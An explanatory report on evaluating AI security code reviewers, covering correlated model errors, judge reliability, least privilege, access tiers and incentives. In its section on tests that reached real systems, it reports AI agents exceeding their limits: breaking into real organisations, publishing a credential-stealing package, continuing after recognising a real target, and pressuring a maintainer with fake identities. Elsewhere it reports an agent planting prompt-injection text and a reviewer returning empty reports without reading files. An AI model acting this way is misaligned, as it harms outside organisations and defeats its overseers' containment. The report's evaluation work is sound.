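Besides difficulty, Yang and colleagues list shared training data, reference descriptions that were too hard to match, and errors by the judge that graded every model as possible reasons all eight models were scored as missing the 23 flaws. The last two would make all eight appear to miss a flaw even if some had found it. Opus 5.5 found six of the 23 when run in Anthropic's security harness, so not all of them were beyond current models.

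Engineers met the same problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voter compares the outputs. The method assumes that the versions will fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption with 27 versions written from one specification. Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, recounts that each version went through a million tests and that the results ruled out independence at the 99% confidence level. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the versions were individually very reliable, but that several failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict.

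Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson point out that they examined only one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. A second version may still be useful, but their result means that nobody can calculate its benefit by multiplying failure rates. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence in life-critical software, because the failure rates are too low to measure. AI reviewers, by contrast, miss so many flaws that a few hundred test cases are enough to measure how often they fail together.

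Language models share errors outside security too. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same one of nine wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. An operator who buys reviewers from two suppliers therefore can't assume the reviewers' errors are unrelated.

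Majority voting suffers most from shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, but a vote gives no way to tell which one. In security review, a proof of concept can show that a finding is correct even if only one reviewer reported it. An operator with several AI reviewers therefore does better to pool their findings and test them than to take a vote.

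### Estimating how many flaws remain

The overlap between two checkers' findings can also give an estimate of how many flaws both missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose reviewer A finds 60 real flaws, reviewer B finds 50, and 40 are common to both. A found 40 of B's 50, or 80%. If B's flaws are a fair sample of all the flaws, A found 80% of the total, so the total is 60 / 0.8 = 75. In general,

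estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both.

The two reviewers found 70 different flaws between them, so the estimate is that five remain.

The calculation assumes that A is as likely to find a flaw that B missed as one that B found. If the program also contains 25 flaws that neither reviewer can recognise, the counts are still 60, 50 and 40, and the estimate is still 75, although the true total is 100. The estimate would be the same if there were a thousand such flaws. It is also too low when some flaws are merely harder for both reviewers to find, because the easier ones inflate the overlap.

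The method can be tested on SecPRBench because the true number of flaws is known. The estimates below follow from the counts Yang and colleagues published.

| Checkers compared | Found by first | Found by second | Found by both | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 sol in a general harness, and in Codex Security | 148 | 126 | 117 | 159 | 265 |
| GPT-6 sol and GPT-5.6 sol | 202 | 148 | 144 | 208 | 265 |
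| Opus 5.5 in a general harness, and in Anthropic's security harness | 192 | 212 | 181 | 225 | 260 |
| Grok 4.6, GPT-6 sol and GLM 5.3 pooled, and Opus 5.5 | 238 | 196 | 193 | 242 | 265 |

Every estimate is too low. The first three comparisons involve one model in two harnesses or two models from one developer, so large overlaps are unsurprising. The last uses models from four developers, but its estimate is still less than one unfound flaw, when there are 24.

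The method can instead overestimate the total if the checkers specialise in different kinds of flaw, because their findings then overlap little regardless of how many flaws exist. Unconfirmed findings can also push the estimate up, since two tools are unlikely to share most of their false alarms. For two AI reviewers with confirmed findings, it is safest to treat the estimate as a rough minimum. An evaluator would get a more useful estimate by comparing an AI reviewer with a checker that works differently, such as a team of penetration testers attacking the running system.

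### AI judges

An AI judge is also a second checker, because it decides whether a reviewer's finding is correct or matches a known flaw. In both benchmark studies, the judge was one of the models being tested. Opus 5.5 graded SecPRBench, and GPT-5.5 graded the Airbnb test.

Yang and colleagues checked their judge, Opus, by having an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the same 2,143 non-empty reports on flawed changes. The two judges agreed on 96.9% of them. The researchers also examined 50 verdicts themselves, with help from a language model. They agreed with the judges in all 25 cases drawn at random from those where the two matched. In 25 cases selected from the disagreements, they sided with Opus 21 times and with Sonnet four times.

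The 96.9% agreement rate shows that replacing one judge with the other would change few verdicts. It doesn't measure accuracy, because two models from the same developer may make the same mistakes. The audit of agreed verdicts is better evidence of accuracy, but 25 correct out of 25 is consistent with accuracy as low as about 87%. The audited disagreements show which judge to prefer when the two differ. They can't be used to estimate overall accuracy, because the researchers picked those cases for their difficulty.

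Opus and Sonnet disagreed about a case in which a curl setting failed to clear an old web address that the program would later send to a server. The reviewer had identified the faulty step but described it as a memory error. Opus gave the reviewer credit, Sonnet did not, and the researchers agreed with Opus. In the four cases that Opus got wrong, it stretched the description of the flaw, supplied a missing step in the argument or combined partial findings. These mistakes give the reviewer undeserved credit, which raises measured recall.

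The results show little sign that Opus 5.5 favoured itself. When it replaced Sonnet as judge, its own entry gained four detections and lost three, while GPT-6 sol gained a net eight, the largest change for any model. The switch put GPT-6 sol six flaws ahead of Opus 5.5 instead of one behind, though the models were statistically tied either way. Both judges come from Anthropic, so the comparison can't rule out a preference they share. A judge from another developer would have been a better test.

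The Airbnb study has weaker evidence. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri have not measured whether GPT-5.5 favoured its own findings when judging, or checked the judge against human verdicts on a large scale. The judge could answer "unknown", which counted as a miss. In change review, it did this seven times for Sonnet 4.6 and once for each of the other models. Sonnet was credited with finding 13 of the 40 flaws and GPT-5.5 with 21. If every "unknown" had counted as a detection, the totals would have been 20 and 22. Most of GPT-5.5's lead could therefore come from the judge's difficulty with the way Sonnet wrote its findings. The researchers suspect that the judge may penalise a correct finding that describes a flaw as poor code quality.

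A model's verdicts can depend heavily on the wording of the question. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution, and asked whether the code met the requirement. With a plain yes-or-no question, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct solutions in one set of tasks. When it also had to explain and repair any fault, it rejected 73.2%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rejection rate rose from 26.2% to 36.0%. In almost half of the explanations for rejecting correct code, the models claimed there was a logic error, and in another 14% they relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task.

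The models are old and the tasks weren't about security, so the exact rates may not carry over. But AWS found that security verdicts were similarly sensitive, though in the opposite direction. When it required models to show how an attack would work, GPT-5.4's false alarm rate on safe code fell from 81.0% to 10.1%, while the share of real vulnerabilities it missed rose from 1.5% to 33.6%. An operator who adds an AI judge to filter findings may therefore only exchange one kind of error for another.

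Contrast's experiment with AI triage had this problem. Claude reviewed 523 findings it had produced, confirmed 1.1% of them and marked 73% as needing more analysis. A panel of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI confirmed 14.9% and left 57% for further analysis. Contrast's engineers then found that half of the findings that got through the panel were false, although SC Media takes this to mean half of the undecided ones. Either way, people still had to do much of the triage.

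### Where a chain of checks can stop

The regress problem, in which every checker seems to need another, arises only if each check is one more opinion that needs the same kind of support. A chain of checks can reasonably stop at something that doesn't depend on such an opinion. Three candidates are running the code, the later discovery of real flaws, and a person who is accountable for the result.

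**Execution.** A proof of concept works or fails regardless of who wrote it, and a sceptic can run it again. Running an attack against Snyk's imaginary database would have exposed the false alarm that 25 runs repeated. Jin and Chen similarly propose catching judges that reject correct code by running tests on both the original program and the judge's suggested repair. If the original passes and the tests cover the alleged fault, there is good reason to dismiss the complaint.

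Someone still has to decide what counts as a failure and confirm that the test measures it, as people did for the SecPRBench cases that replay couldn't settle. But reading a short test is much easier than searching a browser's code for flaws, so each step in the chain leaves less to take on trust. For most reported flaws, checking can reasonably stop once the test has been run, though running tests can't confirm a report that found no flaws.

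**Later discovery.** If someone finds a flaw in code that an AI reviewer had passed, the reviewer missed it, whatever any judge concluded at the time. Of the three, only later discovery can expose a wrong clean report on the operator's own code without anyone having known about the flaw beforehand. To use it, the operator has to keep each report with the exact versions of the code and the tool, and check those records whenever a flaw is found. Airbnb built its test from flaws found this way.

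Discovery can take a long time. The OpenBSD flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found had survived 27 years of other people's reviews, and few operators will keep the same AI reviewer for even two years. A lack of discoveries is also weak evidence unless someone has searched by other means. If everyone who later examines the code uses models that miss the same flaws, the reviewer's record will look excellent while those flaws remain. Attackers may also find a flaw first and keep it secret.

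**A named person who answers for the result** can settle questions that remain after every test has run, such as whether a flaw is serious enough to delay a release. The chain of checks can end with that person because they have the authority to decide and must deal with the consequences, though being accountable doesn't make them right. Curl's maintainers are a good example. They know what the program is supposed to do, they will have to fix any flaw they wrongly dismiss, and outsiders can dispute many of their verdicts in public.

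Human review only works if the reviewer has enough time and information to disagree with the tool. At half an hour per finding, Contrast's 3,560 findings would take one engineer 1,780 hours. An engineer who had to approve or reject them all in a 40-hour week would have about 40 seconds for each. The operator could then blame the engineer for a missed mistake, but the review would hardly improve the chance of catching one.

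## Access: what the reviewer can reach and what its evaluators can see

Access covers three things here: what the AI reviewer can reach, what its evaluators can see, and who may use the strongest models. The operator decides what the reviewer can reach, and even an accurate reviewer can do damage while it works. The developer decides who may use the model. Evaluators depend on both, because the operator holds the code while the developer holds the model and often the records of its work. Without enough access, nobody outside the company can check a supplier's claims, even when they are true.

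### Least privilege, from reading code to touching a live system

Under the rule of least privilege, a program gets only the rights it needs for its current task and loses them when the task ends. The rule is much older than AI reviewers. It limits the harm from a mistake, a trick or a bad judgement without anyone having to predict which will occur.

Suppose a water company wants an AI reviewer to examine the website where customers pay bills and report leaks. The company controls its pumps and valves through a separate network.

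The reviewer needs a read-only copy of one repository and a connection to the model. The company should first remove and replace any passwords that developers left in the code by accident, because the reviewer doesn't need them and the harness sends much of what it reads to the model's supplier. The code may also contain text that an outsider wrote to manipulate AI systems, a technique called prompt injection. *Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes an agent that tried to plant such instructions where other AI systems might pick them up. A hidden instruction could still persuade a read-only reviewer to overlook a flaw, but it couldn't make the reviewer change the code or send a password to a stranger.

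To test a suspected flaw, the reviewer has to run the website. It should do this on a disposable machine with invented customer data, no internet connection and a local store of approved software packages. Otherwise, any malicious package that the website depends on will run with the reviewer's access rights.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a security company's scanner that routinely installed packages from PyPI, the public registry of Python software, to check them for malware. During a test that went wrong, a Claude model published a malicious package there. When the scanner installed it, hidden code in the package took the company's credentials, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems. Anthropic believes the scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. A machine that routinely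 installs untrusted software shouldn't hold credentials that work on other systems.

To write a patch, the reviewer needs permission to propose a change but not to merge it. It also shouldn't be able to edit the build scripts, which turn the source code into the running website. The build system often holds the keys that mark software as genuine, so anyone who can edit the scripts can in effect use those keys.

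Testing the live website requires a separate credential that expires, a test account, a limit on the rate of requests and an engineer who can stop the test. A firewall should enforce the list of permitted addresses, and that list should exclude the pumps. Traffic that only slows a website could interrupt a controller that has to respond on time, so the company should test spare equipment or a simulation instead. AI developers also add their own filters. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), Anthropic still uses real-time blocking to stop most customers approved for penetration testing from testing high-risk safety systems. The company can't inspect that filter, but a separate network protects the pumps even if the filter fails.

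Restricting a reviewer's access can limit the flaws it finds. A reviewer with no internet connection can't look up known vulnerabilities in outside components unless the operator gives it a local copy of the database. A reviewer that sees only one repository may miss a flaw that arises between two. If an evaluator measures a reviewer's recall with broad access, the result therefore may not hold in a tightly confined deployment.

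### Security tests that reached real systems

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its security tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. It reported on 30 July that in six of those tests, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

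In the tests, Claude had to break into a simulated network. The prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment. At one organisation, Claude extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. The malicious package ran on 15 systems, including the scanner. At a third organisation, Claude compromised an internet-facing application. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

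Anthropic concluded that the incidents were closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure, since the models had been told something false. This explains how each incident began better than it explains the later stages. Claude Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was not. An internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it realised the target was real. Anthropic hopes this reflects progress but warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

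AISI disclosed its own incident on 4 August. It had run seven models through 122 attempts at a simulated attack, with internet access deliberately on and the developers' filters off. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test's scope, aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing organisation disclosed further cases the same day.

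Mythos 5 acted out of scope in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, but this is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. Some agents reused accounts and materials that earlier agents had left, so the runs weren't independent. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task seem impossible to solve within scope. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

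The out-of-scope actions began on 25 July, three days before general network monitoring triggered an alert. AISI concluded that containment shouldn't depend on the model complying with its limits. It now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

All of these tests asked a model to attack something, so they are weak evidence about a reviewer that only reads code. They are more relevant to penetration testing, where an operator deliberately gives an agent a target and a network connection. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour in its incidents. The reduced safeguards it offers to penetration testers blocked none of the 50 simulated attacks in one of its own tests, so an operator can't assume they would block such behaviour.

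Developers have also tried to train the behaviour away. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, went out of bounds in 0.07% of graded runs without safety instructions, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. At the lower rate, an operator who ran the agent 1,000 times would still have about a 50% chance of at least one such run. The rate may be higher in use, because OpenAI tested its own model and, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, had included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident in its training. If the graded runs resembled that simulation, the model may do worse in unfamiliar situations.

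### Why stored findings are a target

Until operators install a fix, a description of a flaw is as useful to an attacker as to an engineer. In May 2026 Anthropic knew of 827 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity that it had not yet reported to maintainers. It had reported another 530, of which maintainers had patched 75. That left 1,282 unpatched flaws in open-source software that Anthropic believed to be serious. An attacker who stole Anthropic's list of these flaws would not have to search for them, and stealing the proofs of concept as well would save much of the work of writing an attack. The victims would include organisations that used the software but had never dealt with Anthropic.

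The supplier has a copy of the findings, and an outside triage firm, the maintainer's mailbox and the operator's system for tracking repairs may hold others. Rules against misuse can create another. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for customers who want fewer security filters, says they must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. By default, they must also allow people to review automated safety flags. The retained data includes findings because an AI reviewer's requests contain the operator's code and its answers describe the flaws. Some customers have an exemption, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage that they control.

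Least privilege applies to these stores too. A penetration-testing agent doesn't need last month's findings, and an engineer repairing the billing system doesn't need findings about the payroll system. Once a fix has reached every machine, the operator can delete the working attack and keep only what it needs to repeat the test safely.

Anthropic publishes only totals, examples and hashes until patches exist, to protect the software's users. Evaluators need to see much more than that to check the work, but each expansion of their access adds another place from which findings can leak.

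### Who may use the strongest models

Operators don't need special permission to have an AI model review their own code. Anthropic's generally available models can find flaws in source code, suggest patches and sort security alerts. But their filters may block attempts to validate an exploit, so the restrictions affect checking findings more than searching for them.

Anthropic originally limited its strongest security models to members of Project Glasswing, whom it chose. New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview. A separate Cyber Verification Program reduced the safeguards on less capable models for vetted security teams. On 6 October Anthropic merged the two programs into one with three tiers. The table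 gives the terms as of early December.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, validation of flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
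| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Anthropic and the US government together review each new applicant for the Specialized tier. Glasswing members move into it without a new review for the models they already use. Running a power grid doesn't by itself qualify a company for this tier, and Anthropic expects most infrastructure operators to use the Defense tier.

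The higher tiers require background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic advises customers to treat each grant as privileged access and to keep it in its own workspace. Anyone who stole a key to such an account would get a strong model with few filters, so the keys have had to expire within seven days, and from 15 December the Defense tier no longer accepts them.

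OpenAI's equivalent is called Daybreak. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for security research. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and they need a physical security key. Blue reduces refusals only on certain models, including GPT-6 Sol. Newer models, such as GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards for Blue customers. To use GPT-6 Cyber, a customer needs approval for Red and then a separate approval for the model.

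Blue may not help much with riskier requests. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports figures that OpenAI gave when it launched the tiers and that TechRadar could not verify. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of a set of security requests by default and 2.0% under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, complied with 95.0%. TechRadar describes the requests as ones that defenders usually make. But GPT-5.6 Sol found more than half the flaws in SecPRBench, so the requests can hardly be typical of code review and were probably closer to exploit development.

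The argument for restricting access is that a model that finds flaws for defenders will also find them for attackers. Anthropic argued in June that nobody had safeguards strong enough to separate defensive use from attacks, and it expected other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. On this view, restriction gives defenders a head start, which is most useful if they spend it installing patches.

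The head start shrinks as other models catch up. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers already complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can remove the guardrails from a model with publicly available weights. OpenAI accepts part of this argument, writing in *Daybreak securing the world* that frontier defensive capabilities shouldn't be concentrated in the hands of a few, although it still decides which defenders to approve.

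Restricting access also makes the developers' claims harder to replicate. Anyone can check a single patched flaw by running its proof of concept on the old code. But a researcher has to run GPT-6 Cyber to measure how often it misses a flaw or how many false reports it produces for each real one. An independent researcher can't apply for access, and a university would need both of OpenAI's approvals.

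Neither company's terms include testing its own claims as a purpose of access. An evaluator might still qualify on other grounds, and Anthropic said in June that it would give priority to safety testers in later expansions. But in the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page, Anthropic warned that organisations whose main business isn't defence may be ineligible. It also listed a country's legal environment and a largely military or police clientele as grounds for caution. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, so an evaluator's access depends on the company whose work it is testing.

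### What an evaluator may inspect

How much an evaluator can conclude depends on what the supplier and operator let it see. The table runs roughly from least access to most.

| What the evaluator gets | What it can establish | What it still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Published totals | Whether the figures fit each other and the public record | How the supplier chose and counted the cases |
| Query access | Recall on flaws that the evaluator already knows | Whether the supplier's own results were typical |
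| All findings, including rejected ones | Precision | What the reviewer missed, and why |
| Run logs | What the reviewer examined and whether it stayed in scope | How often it would do the same again |
| The exact deployed version | How reliable the operator's system is | Whether a failure came from the model or a filter |
| The model with safeguards reduced | What the model can do when no filter intervenes | How the product behaves with its filters on |

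**Published totals** are weak evidence on their own. Anthropic announced in October that Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), the published figures come from 33 reports, and the organisations sorted their findings differently. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Outsiders can't confirm or refute either number because the individual findings are private.

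**Query access** lets an evaluator submit code and see the answers, which is enough to measure recall, as SecPRBench does. It doesn't guarantee that the model named on the account is the one answering. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it deliberately set the filters conservatively, and an Anthropic executive told Axios that some legitimate security work might be routed away from the model. An evaluator who overlooked this could attribute another model's misses to Fable.

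An evaluator with access to **the full set of findings** could settle disputes that totals can't. Drawing 400 of the 37,966 candidates on Anthropic's dashboard at random, and getting a correct verdict on each, would let the evaluator estimate their overall precision to within five percentage points. At the half hour per finding that Contrast Security assumed, this would take 200 hours. The sample has to include candidates that the supplier rejected or never reported, because otherwise the supplier's selection would bias the estimate.

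**Run logs** record which files a reviewer opened, which commands it ran and what came back. The Airbnb researchers could see in these logs that Opus 4.7 had sometimes returned an empty report without opening a file. Anthropic also used run logs to discover its three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April. Spot checks would probably have missed them, because only six of the 141,006 runs were bad and a random sample of 1,000 logs has about a 4% chance of including any of the six. An evaluator looking for rare behaviour therefore needs all the logs and an automated way to search them.

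Even with full records of its runs, AISI couldn't say with certainty when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. Evaluators also can't tell from logs how often the behaviour would recur. They have to run the model again to find out, which is why the outside review that Anthropic was discussing with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, would include "sampling access" to the models as well as all the transcripts.

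**The exact deployed version** means the same model, harness, instructions, budget and filters that the operator uses. An evaluator who tests anything else has to argue that the differences don't matter, and in SecPRBench, changing the harness alone altered recall.

**A model with reduced safeguards** lets an evaluator distinguish inability from refusal. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten simulated attacks, with five attempts at each. Without special access, filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under the Defense tier, they blocked 46 and four succeeded. Under the Red Team tier, they blocked none and the model completed 34. An evaluator with an ordinary account would have recorded a score of zero, which describes the filters and not the model's skill. The model scored 67.6% with no safeguards at all, so the Red Team tier took away almost nothing.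 (Fifty pass-or-fail attempts can't produce exactly 67.6%, so Anthropic must have measured that score differently.)

This last kind of access is the most useful for judging danger, but not for judging a product, because an operator who buys a reviewer with its filters on needs to know how that system performs, refusals included. Reduced safeguards also make the test itself more dangerous, as AISI found, so an evaluator who asks for this access should have to show that it can contain the model.

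Many operators get less than query access. Under Anthropic's terms, a security firm can use its approved access to serve customers, but those customers may not prompt the model or see its raw output. In a managed service, they receive only finished reports that the firm's staff have reviewed. This makes misuse harder, but a hospital that buys such a service can't see the findings the firm rejected or check whether an empty report followed a long search or a short one. The hospital could still give the firm code with known flaws and see which ones it reports.

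### When the system changes after the test

An evaluation can go out of date without anyone noticing, because a supplier can change the model, instructions or filters behind a product without renaming it. OpenAI documents some of its changes. With earlier models, a request that didn't specify a Daybreak tier got the highest one available to the customer. From GPT-6.1 Terra onwards, the same request gets standard safeguards. An evaluator who reran an old test script and changed only the model's name could see more refusals and conclude that the new model was worse. OpenAI will also remove the preview version of GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, after which customers can't repeat earlier tests of it there.

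A silent update is harder to handle, because the operator has no reason to doubt the old result. One defence is to keep a private set of known flaws and run the reviewer on them regularly. Suppose the set has 50 flaws and the reviewer normally finds 74% of them, or 37. If each flaw is an independent draw with the same odds, the reviewer will find 31 or fewer by chance about 4% of the time, so the operator could use that as the threshold for an alarm. The alarm would go off in about two runs out of three if an update cut recall to 60%, but in fewer than two out of five if recall fell to 65%. A set of this size can therefore catch a large decline but will often miss a moderate one.

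The set of flaws loses its value if it enters a model's training data. Each run sends the flaws to the supplier, which may have to retain them. The operator should therefore check that the contract keeps them out of training. OpenAI told Daybreak customers in November that they could continue to opt out of having their data used for training. The operator should also record the model's identifier, the harness version, the settings and the access tier with every result, and ask the supplier to announce changes to any of them.

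Freezing the version that passed the test would keep the evaluation valid, but often means forgoing a much better reviewer. An operator who had stayed with GPT-5.6 sol when GPT-6 sol came out would have had a reviewer that missed 54 more of the flaws in SecPRBench than the new one did. It is usually better to run the old version only until the new one has passed the same test, which is possible only if the supplier keeps both available long enough.

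## Incentives: who pays, who is credited and who bears the errors

An operator can measure an AI reviewer's recall, limit its access to the code it needs, and still get results that serve someone else's interests. A conflict of interest exists when people whose judgement others rely on stand to gain from one answer over another. The conflict comes from their position, so an outsider can often establish it from a contract before seeing any results. Results are biased when they err more often in one direction than the other. Incompetence means making errors through lack of skill, care or information.

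A conflict of interest, a biased measurement and an incomplete review can each occur without the others. An assessor with a conflict may still report honestly. Recall measured on public CVEs can be biased even if nobody gains from the bias, because the public record leaves out flaws that nobody has found. In Airbnb's test, Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes reported no findings without opening a file, although Airbnb had good reason to want the flaws found.

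To show that a conflict of interest causes bias, someone has to change who pays the assessor and see whether the results change. Researchers have done this with pollution auditors in India, but apparently not yet with AI reviewers.

### Who gains and who loses

| Party | What it gains from a review | What a false alarm costs it | What a missed flaw costs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Credit for discoveries | Little, unless recipients complain publicly | Little, unless someone traces the miss to the model |
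| Vendor of the review | Fees and renewals | Customers who tire of the noise | Customers, if they learn of the miss |
| Operator | Safer software, and a clean report to show others | Engineers' time | Emergency repairs, lost business and legal claims |
| Maintainer | Safer software | Hours of triage, often unpaid | Reputation and an emergency repair |
| Public | Safer services | Almost nothing directly | Stolen data, or services that stop |

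One company can hold several of these positions. Anthropic and OpenAI both develop models and sell reviews.

The operator's interests can conflict. A software company wants to know about its flaws, but it may also need a document that satisfies a customer. Bright Defense's *Confidence in Automated Pen Testing Drops to 9%* (2026) cites a finding by Cobalt, a penetration-testing company, that 61% of customers now ask for a third-party test report, 13 percentage points more than a year earlier. A company that buys a review only to satisfy customers is better off with a reviewer that finds few flaws, until someone attacks it.

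Leaders and practitioners may also see their organisation's security differently. In a survey for Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026), 57% of security leaders believed their organisation consistently met its deadlines for fixing flaws, but only 15% of practitioners agreed.

### When a finding is worth reporting

An AI reviewer's evidence for a flaw is often inconclusive, so someone has to decide how likely the flaw must be to be real before the reviewer reports it. The people who train the model, write its instructions and filter its output all influence this threshold, whether or not they mean to.

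Let *p* be the chance that a finding is real and *C* the cost of a false alarm. Let *L* be the loss from not reporting a real flaw, minus the cost of triaging and repairing it.

1. Reporting costs *C* if the finding is false, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*.
2. Silence costs *L* if the finding is real, so its expected cost is *pL*.
3. Reporting is therefore cheaper when (1 − *p*)*C* < *pL*, which rearranges to *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

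Contrast Security's assumptions about triage put *C* at $36. If failing to report a flaw in a tool for booking meeting rooms would cost the operator $360 on average, allowing for the good chance that no attacker ever exploits it, the threshold is 36/396, or about 9%. For a flaw in a payment system that would cost $36,000 on average if unreported, the threshold is 36/36,036, or about 0.1%.

At the lower threshold, the operator should be willing to investigate about a thousand false alarms to find one real flaw. Most engineers would reasonably refuse, because *C*, the cost of a false alarm, doesn't stay at $36. Investigating a thousand false alarms takes 500 hours, during which real flaws go unrepaired, and someone who has just dismissed 900 reports is likely to read the next one less carefully. *C* therefore rises with the number of reports, and so does the threshold.

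The calculation also assumes that whoever decides to report bears both costs. If the reporter bears a share *a* of the triage cost and a share *b* of the loss from silence, the reporter's threshold is *aC*/(*aC* + *bL*). When the shares are equal, even at 1% each, this is the same as the operator's threshold. A reporter who bears some of the loss but none of the triage cost should report everything, while one who bears only the triage cost should report only when certain. If the reporter bears neither, the formula becomes 0/0, which is undefined, and the decision depends on what the reporter earns.

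### Why pay per finding breeds noise and penalties breed silence

Suppose a bug bounty pays $1,000 for each accepted report and nothing for a rejected one. If a researcher spends two hours writing a report, at $72 an hour, the report costs $144, so it is profitable to submit any report with more than a 14.4% chance of acceptance. If an AI tool can write the same report for $1, the threshold falls to 0.1%. The bounty and the cost of triage stay the same, but reports 144 times less likely to be real are now profitable to submit.

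The bounty in this example pays only for real flaws, but it still encourages invalid reports. Publicity can be a less strict reward, because a developer that announces how many candidate flaws its model has found gets credit before anyone has checked them. With Anthropic's OSS Scanner, maintainers do most of the triage.

The obvious remedy is to penalise false alarms. Suppose a reporter receives a reward *R* for a real finding, pays a penalty *F* for a false one, and spends almost nothing on writing the report. Reporting is then profitable when *p* > *F*/(*F* + *R*), which matches the operator's threshold only if *F*/*R* equals *C*/*L*. With a $1,000 reward, the right penalty is $100 for the booking tool but only $1 for the payment system. An operator who charged $100 for both would discourage reports about the payment system that had less than about a 9% chance of being real, which is about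 91 times the right threshold. With a penalty but no reward, reporters would do best to report only findings they were certain of.

A prompt can have the same effect without any payment, as Airbnb's instruction to avoid noise probably did. Operators are likely to penalise false alarms more than missed flaws, because they discover the former within hours and may not learn of the latter for years. A vendor that adjusts its reviewer in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it report fewer problems. Customers will be happier, but for a long time they will be unable to tell whether they are less safe.

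### Interested parties on both sides

Developers tend to publish how many flaws they find. *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, repeats one such count from early 2026, when developers using Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly found more than 500 flaws in open-source software that experts had missed for decades. Such a count leaves out false reports and missed flaws, and it can't go down if the next scan performs badly.

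Many critics of AI reviewers, including VulnCheck and Contrast, sell security products. Checkmarx (2026), which sells code scanners, announced that its product outperformed AI models. Its chief product officer warned that tools for checking AI-written code can exhaust budgets "chasing false positives".

A more useful criticism comes from the makers of Xint, an AI code scanner that grew out of work at the security company Theori. In *Xint's False Positive Rate*, Leano (2026) asks how many severe findings the leading models had produced, how many proved false, and how much work it took to check them. He then reports a false-positive rate below 25% for Xint, with three examples.

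| Project scanned | Most severe findings, as rated by Xint | No working proof of concept | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| Ghostscript | 21 | 4 | 19% |
| Postgres | 27 | 6 | 22% |

The OpenSSL scan produced 411 findings, and the 18% false-positive rate comes from testing only 4% of them. Leano acknowledges that false positives may not be spread evenly across severities. But he counts a finding as false whenever his team can't write a working proof of concept, which probably makes the rate for the tested findings too high.

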